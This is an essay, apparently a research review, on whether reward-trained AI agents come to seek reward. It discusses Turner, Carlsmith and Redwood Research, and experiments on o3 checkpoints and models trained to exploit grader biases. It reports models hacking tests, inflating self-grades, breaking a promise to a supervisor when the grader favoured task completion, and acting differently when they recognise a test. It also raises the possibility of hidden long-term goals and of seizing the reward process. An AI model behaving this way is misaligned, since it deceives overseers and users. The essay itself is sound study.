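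The theory also treats every habit as a stored prediction of reward, which Thorndike's law doesn't require. A habit could instead be a preference like those in the policy-gradient example. Sutton and Barto mention that the rat in their maze might link each junction directly to a turn in this way. If the rat keeps running to the same box after we change the value of the reward, we can't tell whether its habit is a stored prediction or a preference.

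A planner looks ahead in the full sense because it represents both what will happen and how good it will be. Whether it represents reward depends on how it scores outcomes. Suppose someone tells the agent that the counter recording rewards from lever A has broken, so A will still deliver sugar but the reward signal will be 0. A planner that predicts the reward signal should switch to lever B, while one with a fixed rule that sugar is worth 1 should keep pressing A. The first planner is closer to a hedonist of the future, but only if we think of the reward signal as something like pleasure.

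### Learning to search for what pays

In the fourth kind of learner, the policy is a network that receives its recent rewards as input and is trained on many related tasks. *RL²* (Duan et al., 2016) described this as using a slow learning algorithm to produce a fast one. The slow algorithm sets the network's weights during training. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, but the network can still adapt to a new task because its internal activity carries information about actions and rewards from one step to the next.

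In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network to choose between pairs of levers. In each episode, both levers had a new, random chance of giving a reward, and the network could press 100 times. Its inputs were its last action, its last reward and the trial number. After 20,000 training episodes, they fixed the network's weights and tested it on 300 new pairs. Within each episode, it learned which lever was better, more efficiently than two standard algorithms that people had designed for such problems. When they removed the reward input, its performance fell to chance.

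A network of this kind can give up a sure gain in order to learn something. Another task had eleven levers. Nine gave a reward of 1, and one gave 5. The last gave 1 or less, but the exact amount revealed which lever gave 5. Pressing one of the other ten levers at random would yield 1.4 on average, while pressing the informative lever would yield only 0.55. The trained network pressed the informative lever first and then went straight to the one that gave 5.

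Wang and colleagues also tested whether the network would act like a planner. Suppose lever A usually leads to the left room, lever B usually leads to the right room, and the left room is the rewarded one in this episode. The agent presses B, ends up in the left room by chance, and gets a reward. An agent that simply strengthens the action it just took will tend to press B again. A planner will press A, because A is more likely to lead to the left room. The network's choices followed the planner's pattern, although the algorithm that trained it uses no model of the environment.

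The network may not have been planning. The levers led to the same rooms with the same odds in every episode, so it could have learned a fixed rule, such as "after a reward in the left room, press A". Wang and colleagues acknowledged that other interpretations were possible. Still, the experiment shows that we can't infer from the type of algorithm that trained a network how the trained network makes its choices.

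Language models can also receive rewards as input in the prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models their own earlier responses with a score for each. The responses improved from round to round, and the team concluded that the models could optimize reward without any change to their weights. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, repeated the procedure but reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones or left them out, and found that the models improved almost as much as with the original scores.

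Kwon and colleagues gave six models the same earlier attempts at coding problems, with true, random or reversed scores. Out of 360 combinations of model and problem, 133 showed an improvement that did not depend on true scores, and only 14 showed one that did. In another test, a model often copied the attempts it saw, including bad ones. When the researchers marked every attempt as a failure, the share of copied answers fell only from 30.5% to about 27%. These models were small or medium-sized, and nobody had trained them to learn from scores in a prompt, so larger or specially trained models might do better.

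*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model across several attempts at a task, so that it learns to explore first and use what it finds later. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on a box-pushing puzzle, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (2026) describes a similar method that trains the agent to maximize only the reward in the final attempt, so the earlier attempts are valuable for what the agent can learn from them.

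Agents of this fourth kind use information about reward, and they can look for whatever is rewarded in a place they have never seen. This does not settle whether they aim at reward. A hiker may depend completely on marks painted on trees, but the hiker's goal is to reach the hut. Similarly, a network might use the reward input as a sign of which lever is the right one to press.

### The training objective and the agent's aim

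Sutton and Barto write that an agent "always learns to maximize its reward" and that its goal is to maximize the total reward it receives in the long run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly describes training as optimizing an AI to maximize the rewards it can expect in future. These descriptions apply equally to the policy-gradient agent, which consists of two preferences and makes no predictions. They therefore do not imply hedonism of the future, though they can sound like it, with reward in place of pleasure.

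The agent's expected reward per press is its chance of pressing A times 1, plus its chance of pressing B times 0.6. At even odds, this is 0.8. Half of the agent's presses are on A, and each raises H(A) by 0.05. The other half are on B, and each lowers H(A) by 0.03, so the average change is +0.01. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to H(A) is 0.1, and multiplying it by the step size of 0.1 also gives 0.01. Sutton and Barto prove that the average change always equals the step size times this derivative. Each update uses only a reward that the agent has already received, yet on average the updates move the policy toward a higher expected reward.

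"Maximize expected future reward" therefore correctly describes what the training does to the policy. The first rewarded press of A raises the agent's expected reward from 0.80 to 0.81, but neither the policy nor the update rule contains the number 0.81. Anyone analyzing the training has to calculate it.

The difference is even clearer in what Sutton and Barto call evolutionary methods. Suppose we make a hundred lever-pressing programs, each with fixed odds of pressing each lever, let them press for a day, copy the ones that earned the most, and repeat until nearly all of them press A. The procedure searches for policies that earn a high reward, but no program learns during its day or receives any information about what it has earned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself describes training as a form of search over policies, and a search can find a policy that scores well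 but isn't trying to.

When Sutton and Barto speak of the agent's goal, they often seem to mean the task its designers have set. They call the reward signal a way of communicating to a robot "what you want it to achieve", and warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even if it loses the game. This advice about choosing rewards is sound whether the program represents reward, wants pieces or has only acquired a strong tendency to capture them.

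A trained agent could still aim at reward. An agent that consists of only two preferences is too simple to have aims, but a large neural network can contain predictions, plans and something like goals, and the same update rule could strengthen any of these that led to rewarded actions. As long as A delivered both sugar and reward, a network would receive the same updates whether it pressed A because it predicted a high reward or because it aimed to get sugar. To find out which, we would have to look inside the trained network or put it in a situation where sugar and reward come from different levers.

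## Arguments over whether training by reward makes reward the goal

It is natural to assume that an agent trained on reward wants reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) bases its claim that an agent's "primary objective is to maximize future rewards" on the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of some numerical signal.

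Training a robot by reward doesn't necessarily make reward its goal. Suppose programmers reward a robot for picking up white objects, and the only white objects in its training room are sugar lumps. The robot's goal may become getting sugar. We could describe that goal as maximizing a number that rises with each lump, as the reward hypothesis says, but that number isn't the reward used in training. In a room full of chalk, picking up a piece would increase the training reward but not the number that counts sugar.

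Written out in full, the inference from reward to goal goes roughly like this:

1. Training changed the agent in ways that tended to raise its expected reward.
2. So the agent now tends to do the kinds of things that earned reward during training.
3. So it does them in order to get reward.
4. So in a new situation it will do whatever it believes will earn reward, even if it has to give up everything that used to come with the reward.

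The mathematics of policy gradients supports the first statement, at least on average and for small steps. The second is usually true of a well-trained agent in familiar surroundings. It doesn't follow that the agent does what earned reward *in order to* earn reward, because what caused a behavior may not be what the agent has in mind. The argument that we must desire pleasure because pleasure keeps our desires alive has the same flaw. The last statement needs further support, since an agent that wants reward might want other things more.

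*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes training as reward maximization but also lists "goal misgeneralization" as one way training can go wrong. The term usually means a model has learned a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Goal misgeneralization could not happen if training by reward always made reward the goal.

### Turner's two claims

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the inference in 2022. Writing about deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network, he claimed that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily", meaning that reward will not be their main ultimate desire. He also claimed that a reward does not express how good an outcome is. Programmers often choose rewards as if they were writing down their preferences, with 1 for a tidy room and 0 for a messy one. Turner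 thought they should instead ask which ways of thinking the reward will strengthen.

His main argument was that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and these need not be about reward. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. Perhaps you thought that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, and that you should raise the slice to your mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward. If you had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger too, and after enough evenings like this you might come to care about reward for its own sake. But reward doesn't automatically produce such thoughts.

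Turner applied this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is probably representing trash and cans while it works, so the button strengthens whatever leads from seeing trash to grabbing it. To the objection that the robot could have started with the thought that putting trash away leads to reward, Turner answered that in a blue room it could equally have started with the thought that putting trash away leads to a blue wall, which nobody worries about. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the wall is blue whatever the robot does. But he could have used the thud of trash landing in the can, which follows the act as reliably as the reward does.

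Another argument is that agents will want reward because training selects for getting it. Turner replied that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't have the goal of passing on as many genes as possible. This one case shows that we can't infer an agent's goal from what a process selected for. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red thing around, then training favors reaching the place and reaching red things as much as it favors getting reward.

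Some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest possible reward, but Turner pointed out that the proofs depend on conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as endless exploration. If those conditions held, and a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would eventually go there and take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real agents will never discover many possible sources of reward.

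An intelligent agent might also avoid some sources of reward on purpose. If the robot works out that it could press the button itself, it may also realize that pressing would train it to press again and so to put away less trash in future. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thought that this was why people usually don't "wirehead", or stimulate their own reward systems directly. The argument applies only to an agent that already has another goal, understands its training and cares about the future. Turner advised trainers to keep the button away from the robot until it could predict the effects of pressing it, since a robot that pressed it by chance early in training would become more likely to press it again.

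### How far he meant the claims to go

Turner expected intelligent agents to value reward to some extent, though less than other things, and he thought some people value it for its own sake. He later added a note limiting the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. A system that chose its actions by searching explicitly for the highest reward would be pursuing reward, as would AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition. He also wrote that he had not yet tried to analyze what happens when training begins with a language model.

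In a footnote, he gave hedonists some support. He thought most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the enjoyment of pizza without the pizza over eating pizza without enjoying it. He doubted that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward prediction error. But if he was right about the choice, pleasure is one of people's aims as well as a cause of their habits, and the human case supports his view of AI less than his pizza example suggests.

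### Turner's reply about reward hacking

By 2025, language models trained by reinforcement learning often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing code that simply printed the answers needed to pass the tests. People called this reward hacking and asked Turner whether it proved him wrong. He replied in a second essay that the term covers two kinds of behavior. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates it. His prediction was about reward optimization, whereas nearly all the known cases were specification gaming. He also cited an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model almost never altered its own reward function, though he noted that reward optimization need not involve tampering.

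Turner was right that these cases don't refute him, but they don't support him either. A model that prints the expected answers may resemble Thorndike's cats, which licked themselves because licking had opened the door, but a model that wanted a high score would print the same answers. Even a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning may not value reward. Turner suggested that the model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it had read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

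Turner did give up one of his arguments from 2022, that an agent has no concept of reward early in training and will already care about other things by the time it acquires one, just as people become attached to their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has read about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Models may also have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and come to act it out. For these reasons, among others, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

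He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that optimizes reward. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose a higher reward over completing the task when the two conflict, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. Its developers must not have told it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, such as by changing the code or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

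This last condition is stricter than Turner's original definition, which required only that an agent reliably choose reward over the task. Suppose a model believes that the automated grader scoring its answers gives higher scores to long ones. A user asks for a short answer, and the model pads it to raise its score. The model is acting for reward, but it hasn't tampered with anything or deceived anyone. Turner's prediction could therefore come true even if models often seek reward in this way.

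### Why training might favor a model that tracks reward

Unlike the trash robot, a model that understands its own training has what Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, called "situational awareness". He agreed with Turner that training does not settle what a model wants, and compared the possibilities to engineers at a company that wants type A widgets. One engineer wants to make exactly those widgets, another wants a good performance review, and a third wants to make a slightly different widget, but all three may get good reviews for years.

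Developers can use training to tell some of these motives apart. Suppose they reward a model for collecting gold coins, and it learns to want gold things because coins were the only gold things it had seen. If they then put it where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than coins, it will collect cupcakes and lose reward, and further training will weaken its interest in cupcakes. Carlsmith gave curiosity as another motive that developers could detect and penalize by creating situations where acting on it isn't rewarded. They can't do this to a desire for reward, because a model that wants reward and understands the situation will do whatever is rewarded. He therefore thought it natural to take seriously the hypothesis that models will learn goals close to reward.

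Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, developed a more general version of this argument in 2025. They reasoned that a motive gains influence if it leads to behavior that causes training to strengthen it. In their example, a coding model earns reward for passing tests and for getting high ratings from a second model, but some of the tests contain errors. A model whose goal is reward will pass the faulty tests and get high ratings too, so training will favor it over a model whose only goal is to write correct code, which will fail those tests.

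A desire for reward is also useful in unfamiliar tasks. A model with a separate motive for each kind of task has no suitable motive for a new kind, but one that wants reward can work out what the grader is looking for. Mallen compared this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing each text. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward is a simple goal and does not require a model to reason about what the reward is good for.

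A desire for reward would do well in training, but several other motives could do equally well. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, a set of narrower motives, perhaps one for each grader, may earn just as much reward. A model might also want something in the distant future and seek reward because a high score makes developers more likely to deploy it. Its desire for reward would then be instrumental. Carlsmith thought there was about a 25% chance that some highly capable, goal-directed models would seek reward in training largely as a way to gain power later.

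There are two more reasons to doubt that models will come to desire reward. Training can't strengthen a way of cheating that the model never tries, so models may stay closer to their earlier habits than the argument suggests. Developers also test models before release, and if a model accepts a credible offer of reward for doing something harmful, they can retrain it or decide not to release it. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore did not conclude that the motive that succeeds most in training must be the one models have in use. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also concedes that their account leaves out how AIs might change their own motives by reflecting on them.

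Sober and Wilson's argument that natural selection would favor parents who care about their children directly has a similar structure. But the most direct desire for natural selection to favor would have been a desire to pass on genes, which our ancestors could not have had because they did not know about genes. Evolution is still a good counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces a desire for it. But because language models do have a concept of reward, evolution is much weaker evidence about what goals they are likely to have.

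It is also unclear what a reward-seeking model would want. Carlsmith suggested that it might care about sensor readings, the opinions of human evaluators or numbers in a database. These motives would produce the same behavior until, for example, someone changed the database without telling the evaluators. Mallen and Shlegeris also described a model that cares about patterns of activity in its own network that training has linked to success. They compared the role of these patterns to that of happiness in people. Such a model would be the closest of these to a hedonist of the future, because the others want something outside themselves.

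### Gwern's learner inside the learner

The writer Gwern argued that Turner's claim fails even for policy-gradient methods, because they can train a network that is itself a learner, like the one that Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of levers. Suppose someone swaps a lever that gives reward with one that doesn't. A simple network with no inputs will keep choosing as it did before until it is trained further, and Gwern agreed that this network is not pursuing reward. But a network that receives its past rewards as input, and has learned that swaps happen, might press the wrong lever five times and then abruptly switch without further training. Gwern concluded that the training algorithm, which contains no model of the levers, had produced an inner algorithm that pursues reward.

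Gwern added that a one-line rule could replace the second network. The rule would repeat the agent's last choice if its recent rewards added up to enough, and otherwise switch. Because this rule makes no predictions, switching quickly is not enough to show that a network is pursuing reward. It is also unclear what this network could be pursuing. Its weights are fixed, so the reward no longer trains it and is only a number it receives as input.

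Gwern and Turner also disagreed about AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that taught itself chess and Go. Both accepted that a program would be optimizing reward if it searched every line of play to the end for the highest reward. AlphaZero searches ahead but relies on a neural network to evaluate many of the positions it reaches. Gwern counted it as optimizing reward and Turner did not. The example can't settle much, because AlphaZero's reward records whether it won, so a desire for reward and a desire to win would lead to the same moves.

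### The opposite mistake

Gwern's objection does work against a different argument, that since reward only shapes the agent, the agent does not seek reward. He pointed out that evolution cannot plan but produced people who can. A process can likewise produce a goal that it does not itself have, so reward can shape an agent into one that seeks reward.

Turner's own account explains how a model could come to seek reward. If you are already thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the rest. He also proposed a way to create a reward optimizer deliberately. Developers would tell a language model to complete tasks to maximize its reward, then train it on what it did, perhaps leaving the instruction out of the training text. Training would still only shape the model, but if the method worked, the model would seek reward without being told to.

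### Why reward seems to have two jobs

Both inferences are tempting partly because theories of learning use one number, reward, both as a signal that updates an agent and as the thing the agent tries to achieve. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) called this "the puzzle of reward" in *Evidentialism about Reward*. The signal should be simple enough for a brain to produce from birth, while the goal should be something the agent values for its own sake, and it is hard to find anything in people that fits both descriptions.

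On one view, which De Font-Reaulx calls nativism, reward consists of inborn signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. We could learn from signals this simple, but if they are also what we aim at, then love and science are merely ways of getting more of them. De Font-Reaulx noted that this is a familiar objection to psychological hedonism. The view also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal. On another view, reward is the achievement of goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children thrive. Those are plausible aims, but if we learned them, something else must have guided the learning. They also seem too sophisticated to function as a simple signal like the taste of sugar.

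His own solution is to treat a reward signal as evidence of a quantity he calls basic value, which is what the mind tries to obtain. He compared this with vision, where light on the retina helps us judge how far away a tree is, but our judgment is about the tree, not the light. Similarly, a pleasant taste may lead you to value a donut, and reading that it contains 600 calories may lead you to value it less without taking another bite. An artificially produced reward would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, so an agent that understood where the reward came from would have no reason to seek it.

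This account is close to Dickinson's theory, in which a rat's feelings inform its planning system about the value of a food. The account explains how reward can teach an agent without being its goal, but it requires an agent that can recognize and disregard misleading evidence. De Font-Reaulx accepts that an agent may never learn what is really valuable if its reward is systematically misleading, for example if healthy eating is valuable but the signal responds to sugar. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts a network's weights after a mistaken reward just as it does after a correct one, even if the network could have recognized the mistake. An AI model might treat its reward as evidence, but the algorithm doesn't make it do so.

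### What the two sides predict

Turner and his critics often expect the same behavior during training, when doing the task well usually earns reward. They disagree about what a model will do when doing the task conflicts with getting reward. Turner expects most trained models to care mainly about things that used to accompany reward, so a model trained to put trash away should keep doing so even if stopping would earn more reward. He also expects a model's goals to depend heavily on what it was already representing when the rewards came.

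On the opposing view, a desire for reward should become more common as models learn more about their training and train on a wider variety of tasks. Models with this desire would be expected to follow the grader's preferences over those of users, and to behave badly when developers openly offer a reward for it. Carlsmith added that they would plausibly try to seize control of the reward process if this brought them more reward on the episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes a model to do well.

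A refusal is harder to interpret. A model that turns down a reward for bad behavior may care about the task, or it may be hiding a long-term goal because it expects developers to reject any model that accepts. A model with a mix of motives might accept the reward in programming tasks and refuse it in conversation.

The most direct way to tell these motives apart is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports such a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Turner's critics would expect this trend, but siding with a grader does not meet his condition that a model must try to influence the reward signal itself.

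## Tests of whether AI models act on what they believe will be rewarded

A coding assistant that fixes a bug may want the code to work, or it may want a high score and expect working code to earn one. We can't tell which by watching it fix more bugs, as long as the grader approves of working code and nothing else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an older example from a video game. An agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. While the coin stayed there, the agent's behavior was indistinguishable from that of an agent that wanted the coin.

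Bad behavior can be just as hard to interpret. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers a model that answers a question, grades its own answer from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. A model that honestly grades a mediocre answer might earn 0.6, but it could earn 1 by giving itself a 1, even if the answer were nonsense. In the experiments, the grades did become inflated. A model might inflate its grades because it has worked out that they are its reward, but a policy-gradient algorithm would also strengthen the habit of giving high grades in a model that didn't know what the grades were for.

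A model's written reasoning can be good evidence that it acted on what it believed would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. This is evidence about only one answer, though, and models can act on a belief about a grader without writing it down. What they write also often doesn't match what they then do.

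Researchers can get better evidence by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. This resembles outcome devaluation, except that it changes the model's belief about how to get the reward, not the reward's appeal. The test requires a model that has beliefs about graders, and many agents trained by reward have none.

### What maze agents come to prefer

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained nearly 300 simple agents to find objects in small mazes. Each agent saw a picture of the maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, such as a red cross, and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two goals in succession. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 runs for each pair.

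The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training on a red cross doesn't determine how an agent should choose between a blue cross and a red ring. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favor in nearly 90% of the remaining pairs.

The rewarded object did not fully determine what an agent came to prefer. An agent trained on a red cross later favored crosses over red things, but one trained on a red diamond mostly favored red things. In general, shape influenced the agents more than color did, and the cross was the most influential shape. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the kind of neural network they used.

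Earlier goals also affected what agents valued later. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favored blue things and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain both results with a simple model, in which an object's value to an agent is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. If the target is 4 and the agent learns all features equally easily, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. A red cross then starts at 2, because it is red, and training on it adds 1 each to red and cross, so red ends at 3 and cross at 1. An agent trained only on the red cross would have given cross a value of 2. If the earlier goal had been a blue diamond, the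 red cross would have started at 0, so red and cross would each have reached 2, while blue and diamond kept their values.

With realistic settings for how easily agents learn each feature, the model predicted the favored object in about 88% of pairs. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order usually mattered less than it does in the example. Brown and Young used only one type of network and one kind of task, and trained each agent once.

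These agents acquired preferences for things that had accompanied reward, as we would expect from Turner's account. But they saw only pictures of mazes and never received the reward as an input, so they had little opportunity to learn to seek it. Consistent choices also don't show that an agent has its goal in mind, because a strengthened tendency to move toward crosses would produce them too. Unlike these agents, language models can learn about their graders by reading.

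### Models that read about their graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used this ability. They trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which are graders meant to predict which answers people will prefer. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases, and it also began to exploit some that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

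*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model, and a simpler kind of training. The same documents described about fifty biases, such as favoring answers that recommend films or put chocolate in recipes. The researchers collected several of the model's answers to each question and scored each answer by how many biases it exploited. They trained the model to prefer the high-scoring answers to the low-scoring ones. They set five of the biases aside by removing every example in which one of them appeared or could have applied.

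After this training, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often. Thorndike's law doesn't explain this, since reward had never followed those responses. The model had to combine what it had read about the grader with a tendency it acquired in training, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned about the pellets. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, the effect of training did not carry over to the omitted biases.

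They also found a pattern of activity inside the network that appeared both when the model exploited several biases and when it read the documents describing them. This suggests that one mechanism produced many of the odd behaviors. However, the pattern also appeared with chemistry and other technical subjects, so it was not simply a representation of the grader.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn to please a grader in ways that nobody has rewarded. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers set out to produce such a model and used special instructions to get examples of the behavior.

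### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To test models that nobody had deliberately trained to please a grader, Højmark and colleagues also used invented documents, including news articles, textbooks and company memos. At first the documents described what only one party wanted, which made the results hard to interpret. A model that reads that graders like a certain style and then uses it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users must like the style. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a model that was trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading about a European law requiring a certain style, the model decided that the leadership would want it to obey the law, and adopted the style.

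The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One choice was between a list comprehension, which builds a list in a single line of code, and a loop that builds it step by step. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

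If one copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored the documents would have a gap near zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents. They described what graders, users and others wanted but never showed an AI model complying, so the model could not just imitate what it had read. The researchers used similar documents about OpenAI's leadership and about the fictional European law. They also repeated the experiment with quotation marks and with two ways of handling errors.

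To check the method, they trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each copy had learned to please. The copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader's wishes conflicted with those of users. The method worked less well for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three longer sets of tasks. But gpt-oss-120b had leaned toward the grader before this training, and the training did move the copy toward users.

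### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, which are versions saved at different points in a training run meant to improve the model's abilities. None had received safety training, so the results may not hold for a finished product. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and the law. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents. On one set of ordinary programming exercises, however, it was unclear whether the grader gap had grown.

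The researchers then tested honesty. The new documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. The model needed a restricted editing tool to complete a programming task, but to get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

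The documents in which the grader wanted honesty changed how often the late checkpoint broke the promise. The documents about task completion had little effect, as it had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents. One possible explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed that graders care mainly about finished tasks. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty and promises in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

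If past reward had simply stamped in a habit of using the editing tool, reading about a grader should not have caused the fall to 9%. The late checkpoint's behavior depended on what it believed about the grader, and in this respect resembled goal-directed action. But this was a single task, far short of the varied tasks that Turner's prediction requires.

### Whether the later checkpoints just remembered more

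A later checkpoint might respond more strongly because it makes better use of the documents. Some evidence supports this. On ten of the task sets, when the reasoning was longest, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents in about 11% of cases and the early one in about 1%. When *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* compared only the answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, the grader gap still grew. But this left very few answers from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on any of the ten sets. Both checkpoints could correctly answer direct questions about what the grader preferred, so the early one had learned it too.

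A more serious difficulty is that the models rarely mentioned what the other parties wanted. On the four sets of tasks where the researchers counted this, nearly all the reasoning about preferences concerned the grader. In one published example, the late checkpoint remembered that the grader liked single quotation marks and used them, without mentioning that the leadership preferred double ones. The model may not have noticed the conflict the experiment set up, so some of what looks like choosing the grader over the developers may be a failure to think of the developers.

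The researchers could answer that what a model remembers depends on its goal. When they asked gpt-oss-120b models about the documents, those trained to please a particular party remembered that party's preferences best. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison with a person who knowingly puts a bonus ahead of an employer's wishes. The honesty test includes at least one clearer case, in which the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, considered how the grader would mark the task, and broke the promise anyway. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it shows what the model can do but may not be typical.

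### Training models to cheat

Reward hacking may be a sign of reward-seeking, but a model may also cheat from habit, and a reward-seeking model may behave well if it thinks the grader wants good behavior. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks that could be passed by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and to the originals. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops on short programming tasks, training to reward-hack raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The reward-hacking models also favored the grader more than the originals did on most other tasks, but the Kimi model showed no clear increase on the broken-promise task.

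The documents didn't mention editing tests, and nobody had rewarded the models for using comprehensions. The gpt-oss-120b hacker had apparently learned to do what graders want in general, not just a single trick. The effect was smaller in Kimi, which fits Redwood's earlier impression that this model had absorbed the training less thoroughly. The documents may also have had less effect on Kimi because they were about OpenAI, which did not make it.

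Other evidence suggests that reward hacking can stay fairly narrow, so that learning to cheat on some tasks doesn't always lead a model to cheat wherever it can. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller model gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution would fail. Its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one benchmark of this kind, but only slightly on another and on a set of shorter tasks where it already cheated often.

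According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that training models on reward hacking can make them misbehave more in situations unlike those they trained on. The models may learn to treat approval as separate from doing the task properly, or they may learn that they are the kind of AI that breaks rules. We would need to test their beliefs about the grader to find out which explanation is right.

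### Models that recognize the test

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt takes far fewer resources than training a model on thousands of documents. When the researchers tried the prompt, both the early and the late o3 checkpoints leaned toward the grader's preference. Unlike in the tests with documents, the late checkpoint did not lean further overall than the early one. The researchers think the late checkpoint was more inclined to reason about the test's purpose. It had also become worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its response to any stated preference.

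GPT-5.5, a later model that had received safety training, was even less predictable. In one version of the test, it leaned toward the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After the researchers added a short label hinting that the task had a hidden purpose, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In one case, it treated the conflict as a test and chose the style that users preferred.

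A model that recognizes a test can seek reward without appearing to. In one response, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Anyone who looked only at its choice would have concluded that it cared about users.

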